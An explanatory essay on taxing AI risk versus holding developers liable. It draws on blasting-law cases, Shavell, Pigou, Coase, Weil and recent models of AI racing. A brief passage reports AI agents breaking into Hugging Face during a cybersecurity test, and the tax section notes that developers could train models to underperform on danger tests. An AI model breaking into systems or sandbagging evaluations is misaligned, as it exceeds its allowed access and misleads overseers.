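# AI risk as an externality: taxes before harm and liability after it

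## The economics of harm to third parties

An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction and that its price does not reflect. Training and using artificial intelligence (AI) systems can create such costs by harming third parties, meaning people who are neither the developer nor its customers. Unless the law makes the developer pay, it has little financial reason to consider their losses. Economists have two standard ways to internalise such a cost, or make whoever creates a risk bear its cost. The state can charge a tax in advance equal to the expected harm, or courts can order payment after harm occurs. Some scholars, most notably the American law professor Gabriel Weil, argue that payment afterwards suits AI better. Their argument draws on an economics of accidents that is much older than AI and usually starts from more ordinary dangers, such as explosives.

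*Dyer v. Maine Drilling & Blasting, Inc.* (Silver, 2009), a decision of Maine's highest court, describes a typical dispute. Between October 2004 and August 2005, a contractor set off more than 100 blasts near the Dyer family's house, the closest about 100 feet away, to make way for a new bridge and its access roads. Vera Dyer felt the whole house shake. By spring 2005, the family had found that the centre of the basement floor had dropped by as much as three inches. The Dyers had no contract with the firm. The price of a blasting job has to cover explosives and wages, or nobody would take the job, but it need not cover damage to a third party's property.

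Steven Shavell (2002), in *Economic Analysis of Accident Law*, points out that buyers who know a product is dangerous will pay less for it, so the seller gains by making it safer even if no court intervenes. Neighbours whom the product endangers can't put this pressure on the seller, because they aren't buying it.

### How carefully, and how much

A blasting firm makes two decisions that affect the people nearby. Its level of care is the precautions it takes with each blast, such as barriers, training and warnings. Its level of activity is the number of blasts it sets off, which it can sometimes reduce by breaking the rock another way. Shavell (1980) introduced this distinction into the theory of liability in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, and a worked example in his later book shows why it matters. The example is abstract, but it fits a blasting firm well enough if its units are thousands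 of dollars.

Suppose a blasting accident would do $100,000 of damage to the neighbours. Without precautions, each blast has a 15% chance of causing one, so the expected harm (the probability multiplied by the loss) is $15,000. Moderate precautions cost $3,000 a blast and cut the chance to 10%. Elaborate ones cost $6,000 and cut it to 8%. The cost of precautions plus the expected harm is $15,000 with no precautions, $13,000 with moderate ones and $14,000 with elaborate ones. Moderate precautions are therefore best. Elaborate precautions would be safer, but they cost $3,000 more than moderate ones and reduce the expected harm by only another $2,000.

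As for activity, the first blast is worth $40,000 to the firm. A second adds $20,000, a third $9,000 and a fourth $2,000, while a fifth would lose the firm $1,000. Each blast with moderate care costs $13,000 in precautions and expected harm combined, so the firm should carry out only two.

A firm that pays nothing for the harm it causes takes no precautions, because they cost it money and save it nothing. It also keeps blasting as long as it gains anything from another blast, which here means four times instead of two. The neighbours then face $60,000 of expected harm instead of $20,000. Correcting one of these problems may not correct the other. A firm that took precautions could still blast four times, which is two too many.

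### Pigou's tax and Coase's objection

In *The Economics of Welfare*, the English economist Arthur Pigou gave the classic account of how one person, while providing a paid service to another, can incidentally harm people who cannot enforce compensation. His examples include a landowner whose game preserve lets rabbits overrun a neighbour's fields, and a site owner who builds a factory in a residential quarter. Pigou argued that a better contract between buyer and seller would not help, because the people harmed are not parties to it. The state can correct the problem, he wrote, most obviously through "bounties and taxes". He cited the British petrol duty and motor-car licence tax, which paid for the roads that cars wore out.

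Economists now call this remedy a Pigouvian tax. It equals the marginal external harm, which is the harm that one more unit of the activity does to others. If the blasting firm takes moderate care, the tax is $10,000 a blast. Each blast then costs the firm $13,000 in tax and precautions, so it stops after two blasts.

But the tax has to vary with the firm's precautions. A flat tax of $10,000 a blast would still limit the firm to two blasts, but the firm would drop its precautions because they would not lower its bill. To get both the number of blasts and the level of care right, the state must charge $15,000 for a careless blast, $10,000 for a moderately careful one and $8,000 for an elaborately careful one. It must therefore know how much each precaution reduces the risk.

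Coase (1960), in *The Problem of Social Cost*, thought that economists were too quick to recommend taxes. Stopping a firm from harming its neighbour harms the firm, so the question is which harm it is better to avoid. If bargaining cost nothing, the parties would settle that question themselves. Coase imagined a rancher whose third steer would destroy $3 worth of a farmer's crops. If the law makes the rancher pay for the damage, keeping the steer costs $3. If it does not, the farmer will offer up to $3 to have the steer removed, and the rancher gives up that money by keeping it. The steer costs the rancher $3 either way, so the herd ends up the same size and the law affects only which of the two is richer.

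This result became known as the Coase theorem. *The Coase Theorem at Sixty* (Medema, 2020) ranks it among the most influential and controversial ideas in postwar economics. Coase called costless bargaining a very unrealistic assumption, because people have to find out whom to deal with, negotiate, draw up a contract and check that the other side keeps to it. One household beside a quarry might manage this. Moderate precautions would cut the household's expected loss by $5,000 and cost the firm $3,000, so both would be better off if the household paid the firm any amount between those figures to take them. With two hundred households, the same bargain is much harder to strike, because each gains from the precautions whether or not it contributes and so has a reason to let the others pay.

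Sometimes there is nobody to bargain with. In the Indiana Supreme Court decision *Cave Quarries Inc. v. Warex, LLC*, Justice Molter (2024) recalls an 1876 case in which debris from a quarry blast severely injured someone travelling down a nearby road. Nobody could have identified the victim before the blast, so no deal was possible. Coase accepted that the government may do better than the market where many people suffer, as with factory smoke, but he warned that government solutions have costs too.

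### Negligence and strict liability

Tort law, which lets injured people sue those who harmed them, is another way to charge for harm. The firm pays only after an accident, but if it expects to pay, it will take the payment into account beforehand. Under negligence, it owes money only if it failed to take reasonable care, while under strict liability it owes money for the harm it causes however careful it was. For example, Illinois Courts' *Ultrahazardous Activities*, a standard jury instruction, makes someone who blasts with explosives liable "regardless of the amount of care used".

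The American judge Learned Hand gave a formula for reasonable care in 1947, under which a party is negligent if it skips a precaution that costs less than the expected harm it would have prevented. In the blasting example, a court that applied the formula correctly would require moderate care, which costs $3,000 and prevents $5,000 of expected harm, but not the further step to elaborate care. A firm that took no care would face $15,000 in expected liability for each blast, while one that took moderate care would spend $3,000 and owe nothing, so the firm would choose moderate care.

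Strict liability leads to the same precautions. The firm bears both the cost of care and the expected harm, so it picks moderate care, which has the lowest total cost, $13,000.

Negligence and strict liability lead to different amounts of blasting. Under negligence, a careful firm pays $3,000 for each blast and nothing for the $10,000 of expected harm that remains, so a third blast worth $9,000 is profitable for the firm. A strictly liable firm pays $13,000 for each blast and stops after the second. The table gives the results in thousands of dollars.

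| Rule | Care | Blasts | Benefit to firm | Cost of care | Expected harm | Net gain to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | None | 4 | 71 | 0 | 60 | 11 |
| Negligence | Moderate | 3 | 69 | 9 | 30 | 30 |
| Strict liability | Moderate | 2 | 60 | 6 | 20 | 34 |

Negligence recovers most of the loss in this example, but that result depends on the figures. Shavell notes that the defect grows with the harm that remains after the firm has taken reasonable care. An extra blast would hardly matter if careful blasting did almost no damage, but if it did a great deal, the main problem would be blasts whose harm the firm does not pay for.

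Courts almost never find a firm negligent for blasting too often, though in principle they could. Shavell explains that they would have to know what each blast was worth to the firm and its customers, as planners in a command economy would. For a similar reason, the negligence rule doesn't reach precautions that a court cannot observe or evaluate. *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities* (Shavell, 2018) gives the example of a construction firm with an old crane. The firm might keep the crane under negligence, because an injured person would struggle to prove that it clearly needed a new one. If the firm were strictly liable, it would replace the crane whenever that cost less than the accidents it prevented. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2008) gives research into safer methods as another example.

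However, victims who expect full compensation have less reason to protect their property or keep it away from the quarry. Courts can reduce the problem by refusing compensation to careless victims, but careful victims may still be near the quarry too often. No liability rule based on care alone can lead both sides to choose the right level of activity, because each side would have to bear the same loss. Shavell thinks the injurer's behaviour usually matters more, especially where the danger is bodily injury, which people try to avoid even when they expect compensation. That seems plausible, though he presents it as an intuition, without measurements, and it is weaker where only property is at stake.

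### Damages and abnormally dangerous activities

Damages are the money that a court orders a liable party to pay. Compensatory damages equal the victim's loss, and the blasting example assumes them throughout. Punitive damages are an additional award meant to punish or deter. An economic reason to award more than the loss is that some injurers are never successfully sued. If an injurer pays in only a fraction *q* of the cases where it does harm *h*, its expected payment under compensatory damages is *q* × *h*, which is too low. Damages of *h*/*q* raise the expected payment to *h*. So a firm that pays for only one in four $100,000 accidents should owe $400,000 when a victim wins.

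American courts apply negligence to most accidents between strangers and reserve strict liability for a few kinds, including harm from an "abnormally dangerous activity". The current definition comes from the third Restatement of Torts, a summary of the law by the American Law Institute that many courts consult. As Molter quotes it, the activity must create "a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm" even when everyone takes reasonable care, and must not be "one of common usage". Blasting is the standard example, and Silver counted at least 41 states with some form of strict liability for it.

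The danger condition makes economic sense because dangerous activities are the ones for which negligence leaves the most harm unpriced. The common usage condition is harder to defend. Shavell argues that if one firm's blasting is dangerous enough to justify strict liability, it remains so when other firms start blasting too. He found no other country with such a requirement and traced it to the advisers who drafted the first Restatement in 1938. Courts have treated dams and the transport of hazardous substances as common. A dangerous technology could thus fall outside this category of strict liability merely by becoming widespread, which is one reason it is uncertain whether AI would qualify.

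Even for blasting, strict liability does not protect everyone. In the Indiana case, the victim was the blaster's customer, a quarry company that had questioned the expense of a series of small blasts. The two firms agreed on a larger blast, which destroyed the customer's asphalt plant. The court held that the customer must prove negligence, while neighbours and bystanders need not. Unlike them, the customer had been able to discuss the size of the blast beforehand.

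Under the example's assumptions, a tax that varies with the firm's care and a rule of strict liability would both lead the blasting firm to the same two careful blasts. The tax requires someone to estimate harm before it happens, but as Shavell notes, it does not require the firm to have enough money to cover an accident. Liability draws on what victims know about their own losses, but it requires an injurer whom they can identify and who can pay. For AI, the question is whether developers should pay before the harm, based on an estimate, or after it, based on the actual loss.

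## Why AI developers are said to pay too little for the risks they create

The developer of a more capable AI model and its customers benefit from the model, but much of the danger falls on other people. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil 2024) calls this the core policy problem of the most advanced AI. In one of its examples, an AI system helps terrorists build a bioweapon, and the developer keeps what it earned from the system while strangers suffer the attack. The same reasoning applies to the blasting firm and its neighbours. But markets do make AI developers pay for some of the harm they cause, so the claim that they pay too little depends on how much harm they don't pay for.

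### What customers already price

Customers who know that an AI product could harm them give the seller a reason to reduce the risk, as they do with other dangerous products. Weil (2025) notes in *The Case for AI Liability* that this pressure is weaker when customers can't easily detect the harm or switch to a competitor.

Business customers can put more pressure on developers to make their models safe. A bank that builds a customer-service assistant on another company's model has to deal with the complaints when the assistant gives wrong answers. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) analyzes a supply chain in which firms that build on a model bear safety-related costs, so they will pay more for access to a safer one. In this analysis, competition between those firms generally leads to more investment in safety. The price may also reflect some harm to third parties. If a court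 would make the bank compensate injured outsiders, the bank has a reason to want a model that does not injure them. But the developer faces this pressure only for harm that someone in the chain already expects to pay for.

One harm that AI prices do not reflect, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, is the use of AI to make intimate images of people without their consent. The person pictured has no dealings with the developer, and the customer who wants the image will not pay extra for a model that refuses to make it. The report adds that companies have less incentive to prevent harm that is diffuse, delayed or difficult to trace. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) counts a wider range of harms, including environmental pressure on local communities and the displacement of workers and artists.

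### Risk before a model has any customers

Customers can pressure a developer only once there is a product to buy, but some of the risk arises earlier, while the developer is training and testing a model. In July 2026, for instance, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test.

Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, divides the risk of humans losing control of AI into two kinds. "State risk" builds up the longer a model of a given capability is in use, because there are more chances for people to misuse it or for it to act against its developers' intentions. "Step risk" comes with each gain in capability, because training a stronger model is itself dangerous. A developer that slows down spreads the same gains over more months, which adds state risk and leaves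 step risk unchanged. In Gan's model, delay therefore reduces risk only if researchers learn enough about safety in the extra time.

A charge for AI risk based on sales would not cover a dangerous model that the developer keeps for its own use. A charge based on training would be the same whether the developer later released the model with good safeguards or with none.

### A release that pays the firm and costs everyone else

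An invented example shows how the incentives can go wrong. A developer has finished a model that is good at finding software flaws. A defect in the model would cost customers $40 million in wasted work, and the developer can repair it for $10 million. Customers who know about the defect will pay $40 million less for the model, so the developer repairs it.

With that done, the developer expects a profit of $150 million, and its customers expect to gain $30 million more than they pay. There is also a 2% chance that criminals will use the model to shut down the computers of hospitals that never bought it, at a cost of $10 billion, so the expected harm is $200 million. Further testing and safeguards would cost the developer $40 million and reduce the chance to 0.5% and the expected harm to $50 million. The table gives the results in millions of dollars and leaves out any benefit to outsiders.

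| Decision | Developer's profit | Customers' gain | Expected harm to outsiders | Net gain to everyone | Developer's profit if it pays for the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | 150 | 30 | 200 | −20 | −50 |
| Test, then release | 110 | 30 | 50 | 90 | 60 |
| Never release | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The developer releases the model immediately, although society would be better off if the model were never released. If the developer had to pay for the harm, it would do the extra testing before release, so internalising the risk need not stop the product.

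A product with an external cost can still do more good than harm. If the chance of an attack on the hospitals were 1% to begin with, the immediate release would leave society as a whole $80 million better off. The developer would still be paying too little for the risk, and the extra testing would still be worth slightly more than it cost.

### What it is worth to reduce the risk

The actual size of the gap is much harder to estimate. Economists have instead asked how much a society should be willing to spend on making AI safer. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, considers the risk that AI kills everyone. He starts with the value of about $10 million that US government agencies assign to one life when they write safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death would be worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year of US economic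 output (GDP) per person, about $85,000.

In his model, people divide their income between consumption and spending that reduces a one-time risk of extinction. They have the balance right when

*s* / (1 − *s*) = *η* × *δ* × *v*

Here *s* is the share of income spent on reducing the risk, *δ* is the risk, *v* is the value of a person's remaining life in years of consumption, and *η* is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones first assumes a risk of 1%, a life worth 180 years of consumption and a very cautious *η* of 0.01. The right-hand side is then 1.8%, so a society should spend a little under 2% of its GDP on reducing the risk.

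His full calculation gives a figure much larger than 1.8% because its assumptions make the money much more effective, with an *η* of about 0.275. It assumes a 1% risk over the next ten years, half of which no amount of money can remove. It also assumes that spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of the rest, and it gives no weight to future generations. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

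Nobody has measured how effective such spending would be, so Jones ran the model 10 million times with inputs drawn from wide ranges, such as zero to 2% for the risk. The best share of GDP to spend averaged 8.1%. It was at least 1% in 65% of the runs and zero in a third, because the risk was very small or money did little to reduce it. Jones told Gilson (2026) that the right amount was "way bigger than anything we're spending now", and suggested at least 1% of US GDP, or more than $310 billion a year. This matches most of his runs, but a reader who doubts that spending can reduce the risk much has no reason to accept it.

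*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) finds that society should be willing to give up at least 10% of its consumption every year to avoid an AI disaster, even at the very low probability of disaster it takes from the AI researcher Yann LeCun. The paper assumes that this payment guarantees a good outcome, whereas Jones's spending removes only part of the risk, so the 10% figure is closer to a measure of what is at stake than to a budget.

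Both estimates concern what society as a whole should spend, whoever provides the money, so they do not show how much developers underpay. They suggest, however, why a developer would not spend that much on its own. Nearly all of the value of the spending comes from protecting other people's lives, and the developer cannot charge those people for it. Jones concludes that the AI companies' actions have "huge externalities".

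### Reasons to think that developers already pay

An AI catastrophe that killed everyone would kill the developers too, but they would bear only a tiny part of the total loss, so self-interest gives them too little incentive to prevent it. At $10 million a life, a 1% risk of killing the roughly 340 million people in the United States is an expected loss of $34 trillion. A company worth $1 trillion that considered only its own value would count the same risk as an expected loss of $10 billion. Including the chief executive's life would add $100,000.

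Competition can weaken even this incentive. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide their resources between speed and safety as they compete to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can perform a wide range of cognitive tasks. Once there are enough firms, they all keep racing even though they can expect reaching AGI to leave them worse off. Dziuda explains in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe will hurt a firm whether or not it races, so it may as well race and hope to win.

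The objection is stronger when the danger is high. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose how fast to develop AI while safety improves at a steady rate. A disaster would end both firms' profits. The firms race when the risk is low, but racing at full speed no longer makes sense for them when it is high. At intermediate risk, either racing or restraint can last, depending on what each firm expects of the other. So self-interested firms can hold back without a tax or lawsuit. However, restraint is harder to sustain if a firm can hide its progress for a while, because it can build up a lead before its rival responds. The result also depends on the firms knowing how dangerous their technology is, an assumption that Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles drop in a model discussed later.

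A developer's reputation also gives it a reason to be careful. A company whose model shuts down a hospital may lose customers who were never at risk themselves. But this happens only if the public can connect the harm to the company and customers care enough to leave. Even then, the company cannot lose more than its future business is worth. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes several developers' voluntary safety frameworks, which concern for reputation might encourage. The report finds little evidence so far about how well these frameworks work, and cites a study showing that companies kept earlier voluntary commitments unevenly.

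The objection from existing law is stronger, because people injured by AI can already sue. Weil accepts that tort law should, in theory, make developers pay, but he argues in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* that American law falls short in practice. Victims generally have to prove negligence, and choosing not to build or release a system does not count as a reasonable precaution that the developer failed to take. The same gap lets a careful firm blast too often. In the hospital example, a court might ask whether the developer had run the usual tests, but not whether it should have released the model.

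Weil's other reason is that most of the expected harm may lie in disasters too large for any company or insurer to pay for. A court cannot make a defendant pay more than it has, and no courts would exist after human extinction. These replies are consistent with the law making developers pay something, perhaps a good deal for ordinary accidents, but they are much stronger for the rare disasters that dominate Jones's calculations.

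### Safety research as a public good

Even if developers had to pay for all the harm their systems caused, they would still do too little research into making AI safe. Weil (2024) explains in *The limits of liability* that such research is a public good. One company's use of an idea leaves no less of it for others, and once the idea is known, it is hard to stop them from using it.

Suppose five developers each expect to pay $100 million for accidents, and an $80 million research project would show all of them how to halve that sum. The project would save them $250 million in total, but the developer that did the research would save only $50 million, so none of them has a reason to start. The same problem arises if each developer pays its $100 million as a tax instead. Either charge makes a developer willing to spend up to $50 million on the project, but neither rewards it for preventing accidents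 at other companies. A developer could keep its discovery secret to gain an advantage, but then the others would go on having accidents they could have avoided.

Weil therefore recommends prizes and other public subsidies for safety research, alongside liability. A tax has the advantage of raising money that a government could spend on this research. Jones ends his paper by asking whether to fund it by taxing the specialised chips that AI runs on. The higher price of chips would not by itself produce the research, so the government would have to spend the revenue on it.

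### Racing between developers

Racing creates a different problem, because part of what a developer gains by being fast is a loss to its rivals. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) separates this problem from the underpricing of risk. In the paper's model, three companies choose how much of their computing power to put into making AI more capable. A company that gets ahead is more likely to win a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any company destroys the value of all three.

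Gan calculates how much safer an extra month would have to make the world before a company would accept the delay. He measures safety by the cumulative hazard, which is the monthly risk of catastrophe added up over the whole period. If the companies could choose one pace for everybody, they would accept a month's delay for a reduction of 0.25 percentage points. That compensates them only for receiving their profits later, because one of them will win the prize whatever the pace. A company that sets its own pace also loses some of its chance of winning with each month's delay, so it would require another 2.5 points, or 2.75 in total, even if it counted all of the hazard it created. But it counts only a third, because the rest of the loss falls on its two rivals, so it requires a reduction of about 8.3 points.

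The table shows what this does to the pace of research and to the probability of catastrophe.

| What the companies face | Computing power spent on capability research | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Racing, with each counting a third of its own hazard | 50% | 75% |
| Racing, with each counting all of its own hazard | 3.1% | 33% |
| No race, with each counting a third of its own hazard | 0.33% | 12% |
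| One common pace for all | 0.06% | 6% |

Making each company bear its own hazard removes more than half of the risk in this model, but leaves it more than five times as high as under a common pace. The exact figures deserve little weight, because Gan took the 75% chance of catastrophe from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chose the strength of the competition so that the racing companies would use half their computing power for research. When he starts from 25% instead, making companies bear their own hazard slows them more than ending the race does.

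His companies also ignore losses to the public. A tax or damages award that covered those losses would be much larger and would slow the companies further. But it would not remove the distortion, because the winning company treats the prize as a gain, while for society it is mostly a transfer from one company to another. A tax equal to the expected harm leaves that reward for speed in place, so a government that wanted to cancel it would have to set the tax higher than that harm. Liability cannot cancel the reward, because a company that loses the race has no claim against the winner.

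Some harm caused by racing is also too indirect for a lawsuit. In Weil's example, Meta publishes a model, and Chinese developers learn enough from it to catch up. OpenAI then hurries, takes less care and releases a system that injures someone. OpenAI might have to pay, but Weil thinks it implausible that a court would hold Meta liable.

One company slowing down alone does not help much. In Gan's model, if one company adopts the common pace and the other two remain free to choose, the probability of catastrophe falls only from 75% to 57%. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, provides for safety audits but sets no limit on speed, so Gan predicts that it will not slow the race. Weil suggests international coordination and exemptions from antitrust law, which might otherwise prevent competitors from agreeing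 on a slower pace.

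## What a tax on AI risk would have to measure

A government that wants to tax AI developers for the risks they create must choose what to count (the tax base) and how much to charge for each unit (the rate). Weil contrasts AI with carbon dioxide, for which both choices are easier than for almost any other harm.

### Setting a price on carbon

A carbon tax is charged per tonne of carbon dioxide, which an emitter can calculate from a fuel bill. Prest (2026), in *Adopting the Social Cost of Carbon for State Benefit-Cost Analysis*, estimates that natural gas emits 0.0548 tonnes per thousand cubic feet, so a building that burns 200 thousand cubic feet a year emits about 11 tonnes. Carbon dioxide mixes throughout the atmosphere, so a tonne does about the same damage no matter who emits it or where.

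The rate is the social cost of carbon, meaning the monetary value of the damage done by one more tonne of carbon dioxide. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) projected population, economic output and emissions to the year 2300. It then estimated how the emissions would change temperatures and sea levels, what the resulting deaths, crop losses, energy use and coastal flooding would cost, and how much the later losses are worth today. It did this for 10,000 scenarios, each with and without extra carbon dioxide, and averaged the difference per tonne. The estimate for a tonne emitted in 2026 is $215, in 2020 prices. It rises to $365 if future losses are given more weight and falls to $133 if they are given less.

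Such a price can change a decision. In Prest's example, an agency can heat a building for $400 and two tonnes of emissions, for $500 and one tonne, or for $800 and none. The first option is cheapest if emissions are ignored. At $190 a tonne, the full costs are $780, $690 and $800, so the agency should pay the extra $100 to avoid a tonne of emissions.

A tax also suits carbon because its victims have nobody to sue, since, as Weil notes, it is extremely difficult to trace a particular climate harm to a particular emission. He thinks harm from AI can often be traced afterwards, but an outsider can't easily see beforehand how much a developer's decision adds to the risk.

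The carbon figure is less certain than it looks. Federal agencies used $51 a tonne before the EPA's revision, and the EPA withdrew its new estimates in March 2025. The Center on Global Energy Policy's *The Social Cost of Carbon Is Gone*, a commentary by an economist who had worked on the official figure, argues that swapping one reasonable assumption for another can produce virtually any number. Britain stopped estimating the damage in 2009. It now bases its figure on the cost of meeting its legal emissions targets, which gives £273 a tonne for 2025, plus or minus 50%, according to the Regulatory Policy Committee's *Carbon valuation* (2025).

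The British method still depends on counting emissions in tonnes, which lets a government set a target for them. If a government decided to halve the risk from AI within ten years, it would have no way to measure whether it had succeeded. A tax on AI risk therefore lacks a measurable base, a problem that comes before the choice of rate.

### What a government could count

**Training compute** is the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) lists the number of operations a company performs as a possible base for a Pigouvian tax, alongside data centres' electricity use and carbon emissions. Compute indicates the scale of a project, and bigger training runs have generally produced more capable models. The EU's AI Act already presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations.

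Developers can get the same capability with less training. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) describes four ways: fine-tuning a smaller existing model, reusing parts of other models, expanding a model, and letting a model do more computing each time it answers. A capability that needs 10²⁶ training operations in one design may need only 10²⁴ in a design that does more computing per answer. A tax on training would then fall by 99% while the danger stayed the same.

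Training methods also improve. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Suppose a developer owes $100 million in tax this year for training a model that could help someone design a pathogen. Next year a rival could train an equally dangerous model and owe between $1.7 million and $33 million. The government could raise the rate, but it would have to know how fast the compute requirement was falling, and the higher rate would also make harmless computing more expensive, including the computing used for safety tests. Someone who fine-tuned a published model to remove its safeguards would still owe very little, because fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the original compute, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026).

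**Tokens** are the small pieces of text in which AI companies measure and bill the use of their models. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, propose a surcharge on tokens, for instance 10% of the price. They offer it as a remedy for unemployment and lost tax revenue, not for catastrophe. A risk tax based on tokens would track the part of the danger that grows as more people use a model. Like any charge on sales, it would miss training and internal use, and it would treat a token of malicious code the same as a token of poetry.

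Token counts are also easy to misreport. A company can divide the same text into fewer tokens, secretly serve a cheaper model, or leave out the hidden tokens a model generates while reasoning. Irwin and colleagues want cloud companies to check the counts, and propose a standard charge for each type of model where the checks fail. They concede that researchers have not yet solved either problem, so for now auditors would need to look inside the models. A business that runs a downloadable model on its own machines buys no tokens, so it would pay no tax. A high token tax could therefore increase the danger by moving users away from providers that can monitor for misuse and onto unmonitored machines.

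**Revenue or profit** is much easier to tax, since tax offices already collect the figures. But both measure the size of the business, which is a poor guide to the danger. A developer that gives a dangerous model away has no revenue from it. A profit tax also doesn't make testing more worthwhile. In the earlier hospital example, releasing the model at once would earn the developer $150 million before a 20% profit tax and $120 million after it, while testing first would earn $110 million before the tax and $88 million after it, so the developer would still skip the tests. Companies can also reduce the tax by booking profits in low-tax countries or relabelling AI income as something else.

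A tax on **measured danger** would come closer to taxing the harm itself. Avi-Yonah (2025), in *Can Tax Policy Help Us Control Artificial Intelligence?*, proposes an index for each kind of harm, such as the number of false statements a model makes or the share of copyrighted work in its training data. Each AI program would count as a legal person, separate from the company that owns it, and would pay income tax at a rate based on its scores. The government could revise the indices as the technology changed.

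A risk index could count common errors. Catastrophes are too rare to count, so the index would have to rely on tests of what a model could do, such as breaking into a computer network. Such a test doesn't show who will have access to the model or how good its safeguards are. Hospitals can also use the same skill to find and repair flaws in their own networks. Taxing developers on the results would reward them for training a model to do badly on the test and for not looking very hard for dangers that would raise their tax. Faivre and Cen, who consider tax exemptions for models that do well on safety benchmarks, warn that firms may pass the test while doing little to reduce the underlying risk.

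**Release** is the last candidate. A charge on each release falls when outsiders gain access to a model, which matters most for models that anyone can download, because the developer can't take them back. But it would come too late for harm during testing, such as the Hugging Face break-in. Developers could avoid it by keeping their strongest models for internal use, or by presenting a new model as an update to an old one. Unlike tonnes of carbon dioxide, releases can range from harmless to very dangerous, so the government would need a separate rate for each one.

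### The rate for a single release

The right tax on releasing an AI system is the expected harm from the release. Weil gives the example of a system with a 0.2% chance of causing $1 trillion of harm, which makes the expected harm $2 billion. This calculation is easy, but someone first has to estimate the probability.

Suppose a developer expects to earn $20 billion from a new model. A catastrophe would cost outsiders $1 trillion, and the developer can halve the chance of one by spending $2 billion on safeguards. The tax equals the expected harm, so the safeguards also halve the tax. The table gives the amounts in billions of dollars for three estimates of the chance of catastrophe without safeguards.

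| Estimated chance | Tax without safeguards | Tax with safeguards | What the developer does | Profit after tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 | 0.5 | Releases without safeguards | 19 |
| 1% | 10 | 5 | Releases with safeguards | 13 |
| 10% | 100 | 50 | Does not release | 0 |

The highest of the three estimates gives a tax 100 times the lowest, and each leads to a different decision. For carbon, the EPA's highest value is less than three times its lowest. The cost of the catastrophe is just as hard to estimate. If each life is valued at $10 million, the death of everyone in the United States would be a loss 3,400 times the $1 trillion assumed here.

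The same disagreement about risk extends to whether anyone should build the most powerful systems at all. In the baseline case of *The Economics of p(doom)*, AI that raises economic growth to 30% a year is worth developing only if the one-off risk of extinction is below 0.28%. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% would therefore build a system that someone who puts it at 10% would reject.

Since Frank Knight's work in 1921, economists have distinguished risk, where people can measure the probabilities, from uncertainty, where they cannot. A car insurer deals with risk because it can count the crashes of millions of earlier drivers. There is no such record for AI catastrophes of the kind in the table, so estimates of their probability rest on theory, analogy and judgement.

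Averaging the estimates does not solve this problem, because no record of past cases shows how much weight each one deserves. With equal weights, the three estimates in the table average 3.7%, and the tax is $37 billion. The developer would then lose half a billion dollars even with the safeguards, so it would not release the model. If the government used the middle estimate of 1% instead, the developer would release the model with safeguards and make $13 billion.

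### The taxes that Faivre and Cen match to AI's harms

The most detailed survey of AI taxes so far, published by Faivre and Cen in July 2026, gives three purposes for taxing AI: to discourage harmful activity, to pass some of the gains to people who bear the costs, and to pay for oversight. It does not require every tax to equal the harm. A tax meant to change behaviour should fall as close as possible to the activity that does the damage, but one meant to raise money can fall on profits, even if they have little to do with the damage. The table shows which taxes the survey considers for the main harms.

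| Harm | Taxes considered | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Lost payroll taxes when AI replaces workers | Payroll tax on AI labour, tax on AI profits, or tax on businesses' use of AI | An AI system has no wage to tax, and profits do not show which firms replaced workers |
| Data centres' use of electricity and water | Tax on tokens, on purchases of computing, or on each kilowatt-hour and gallon | A token tax misses training, and a gallon matters more where water is scarce |
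| Catastrophic, biological and misinformation risks of large models | Tax on profits above an ordinary level | It falls equally on good and harmful uses |
| Loss of privacy, and discrimination | Possibly none | A price may suggest that some violation is acceptable |

Faivre and Cen give up on using a tax to correct developers' incentives around catastrophic risk. They call the probability and the expected harm inherently speculative, and they accept that a tax on unusually high profits does not price particular harms at the margin. Such a tax gives a developer no added reason to adopt a safeguard. They also consider charging only for models above a certain size, but expect companies to restructure to stay below the cutoff. They argue for the profit tax because it takes money from the firms that gain most from large models, even when nobody can trace the damage to a particular system. Although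 they favour taxing AI, their treatment of catastrophe supports Weil's view that the risk is too hard to measure for a corrective tax.

The taxes and proposals they list have little to do with catastrophe either. Senator Bernie Sanders has introduced a bill for a one-time tax on large AI companies, based on their stock, to start a public wealth fund. Senator Mark Kelly has proposed that technology firms pay into a fund for workers, infrastructure and environmental repair. Senator Elizabeth Warren has called for an AI tax that takes account of data centres' energy use. OpenAI has revived a proposal by its chief executive, Sam Altman, to share the gains from owning AI companies.

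Virginia has passed what appears to be the first tax in the United States on data centres' electricity. Under the Virginia General Assembly's *Data Center Electricity Consumption Tax* (2026), operators pay 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour from July 2026 until July 2028. The state keeps at most $600 million a year and refunds the rest to operators in proportion to what they paid.

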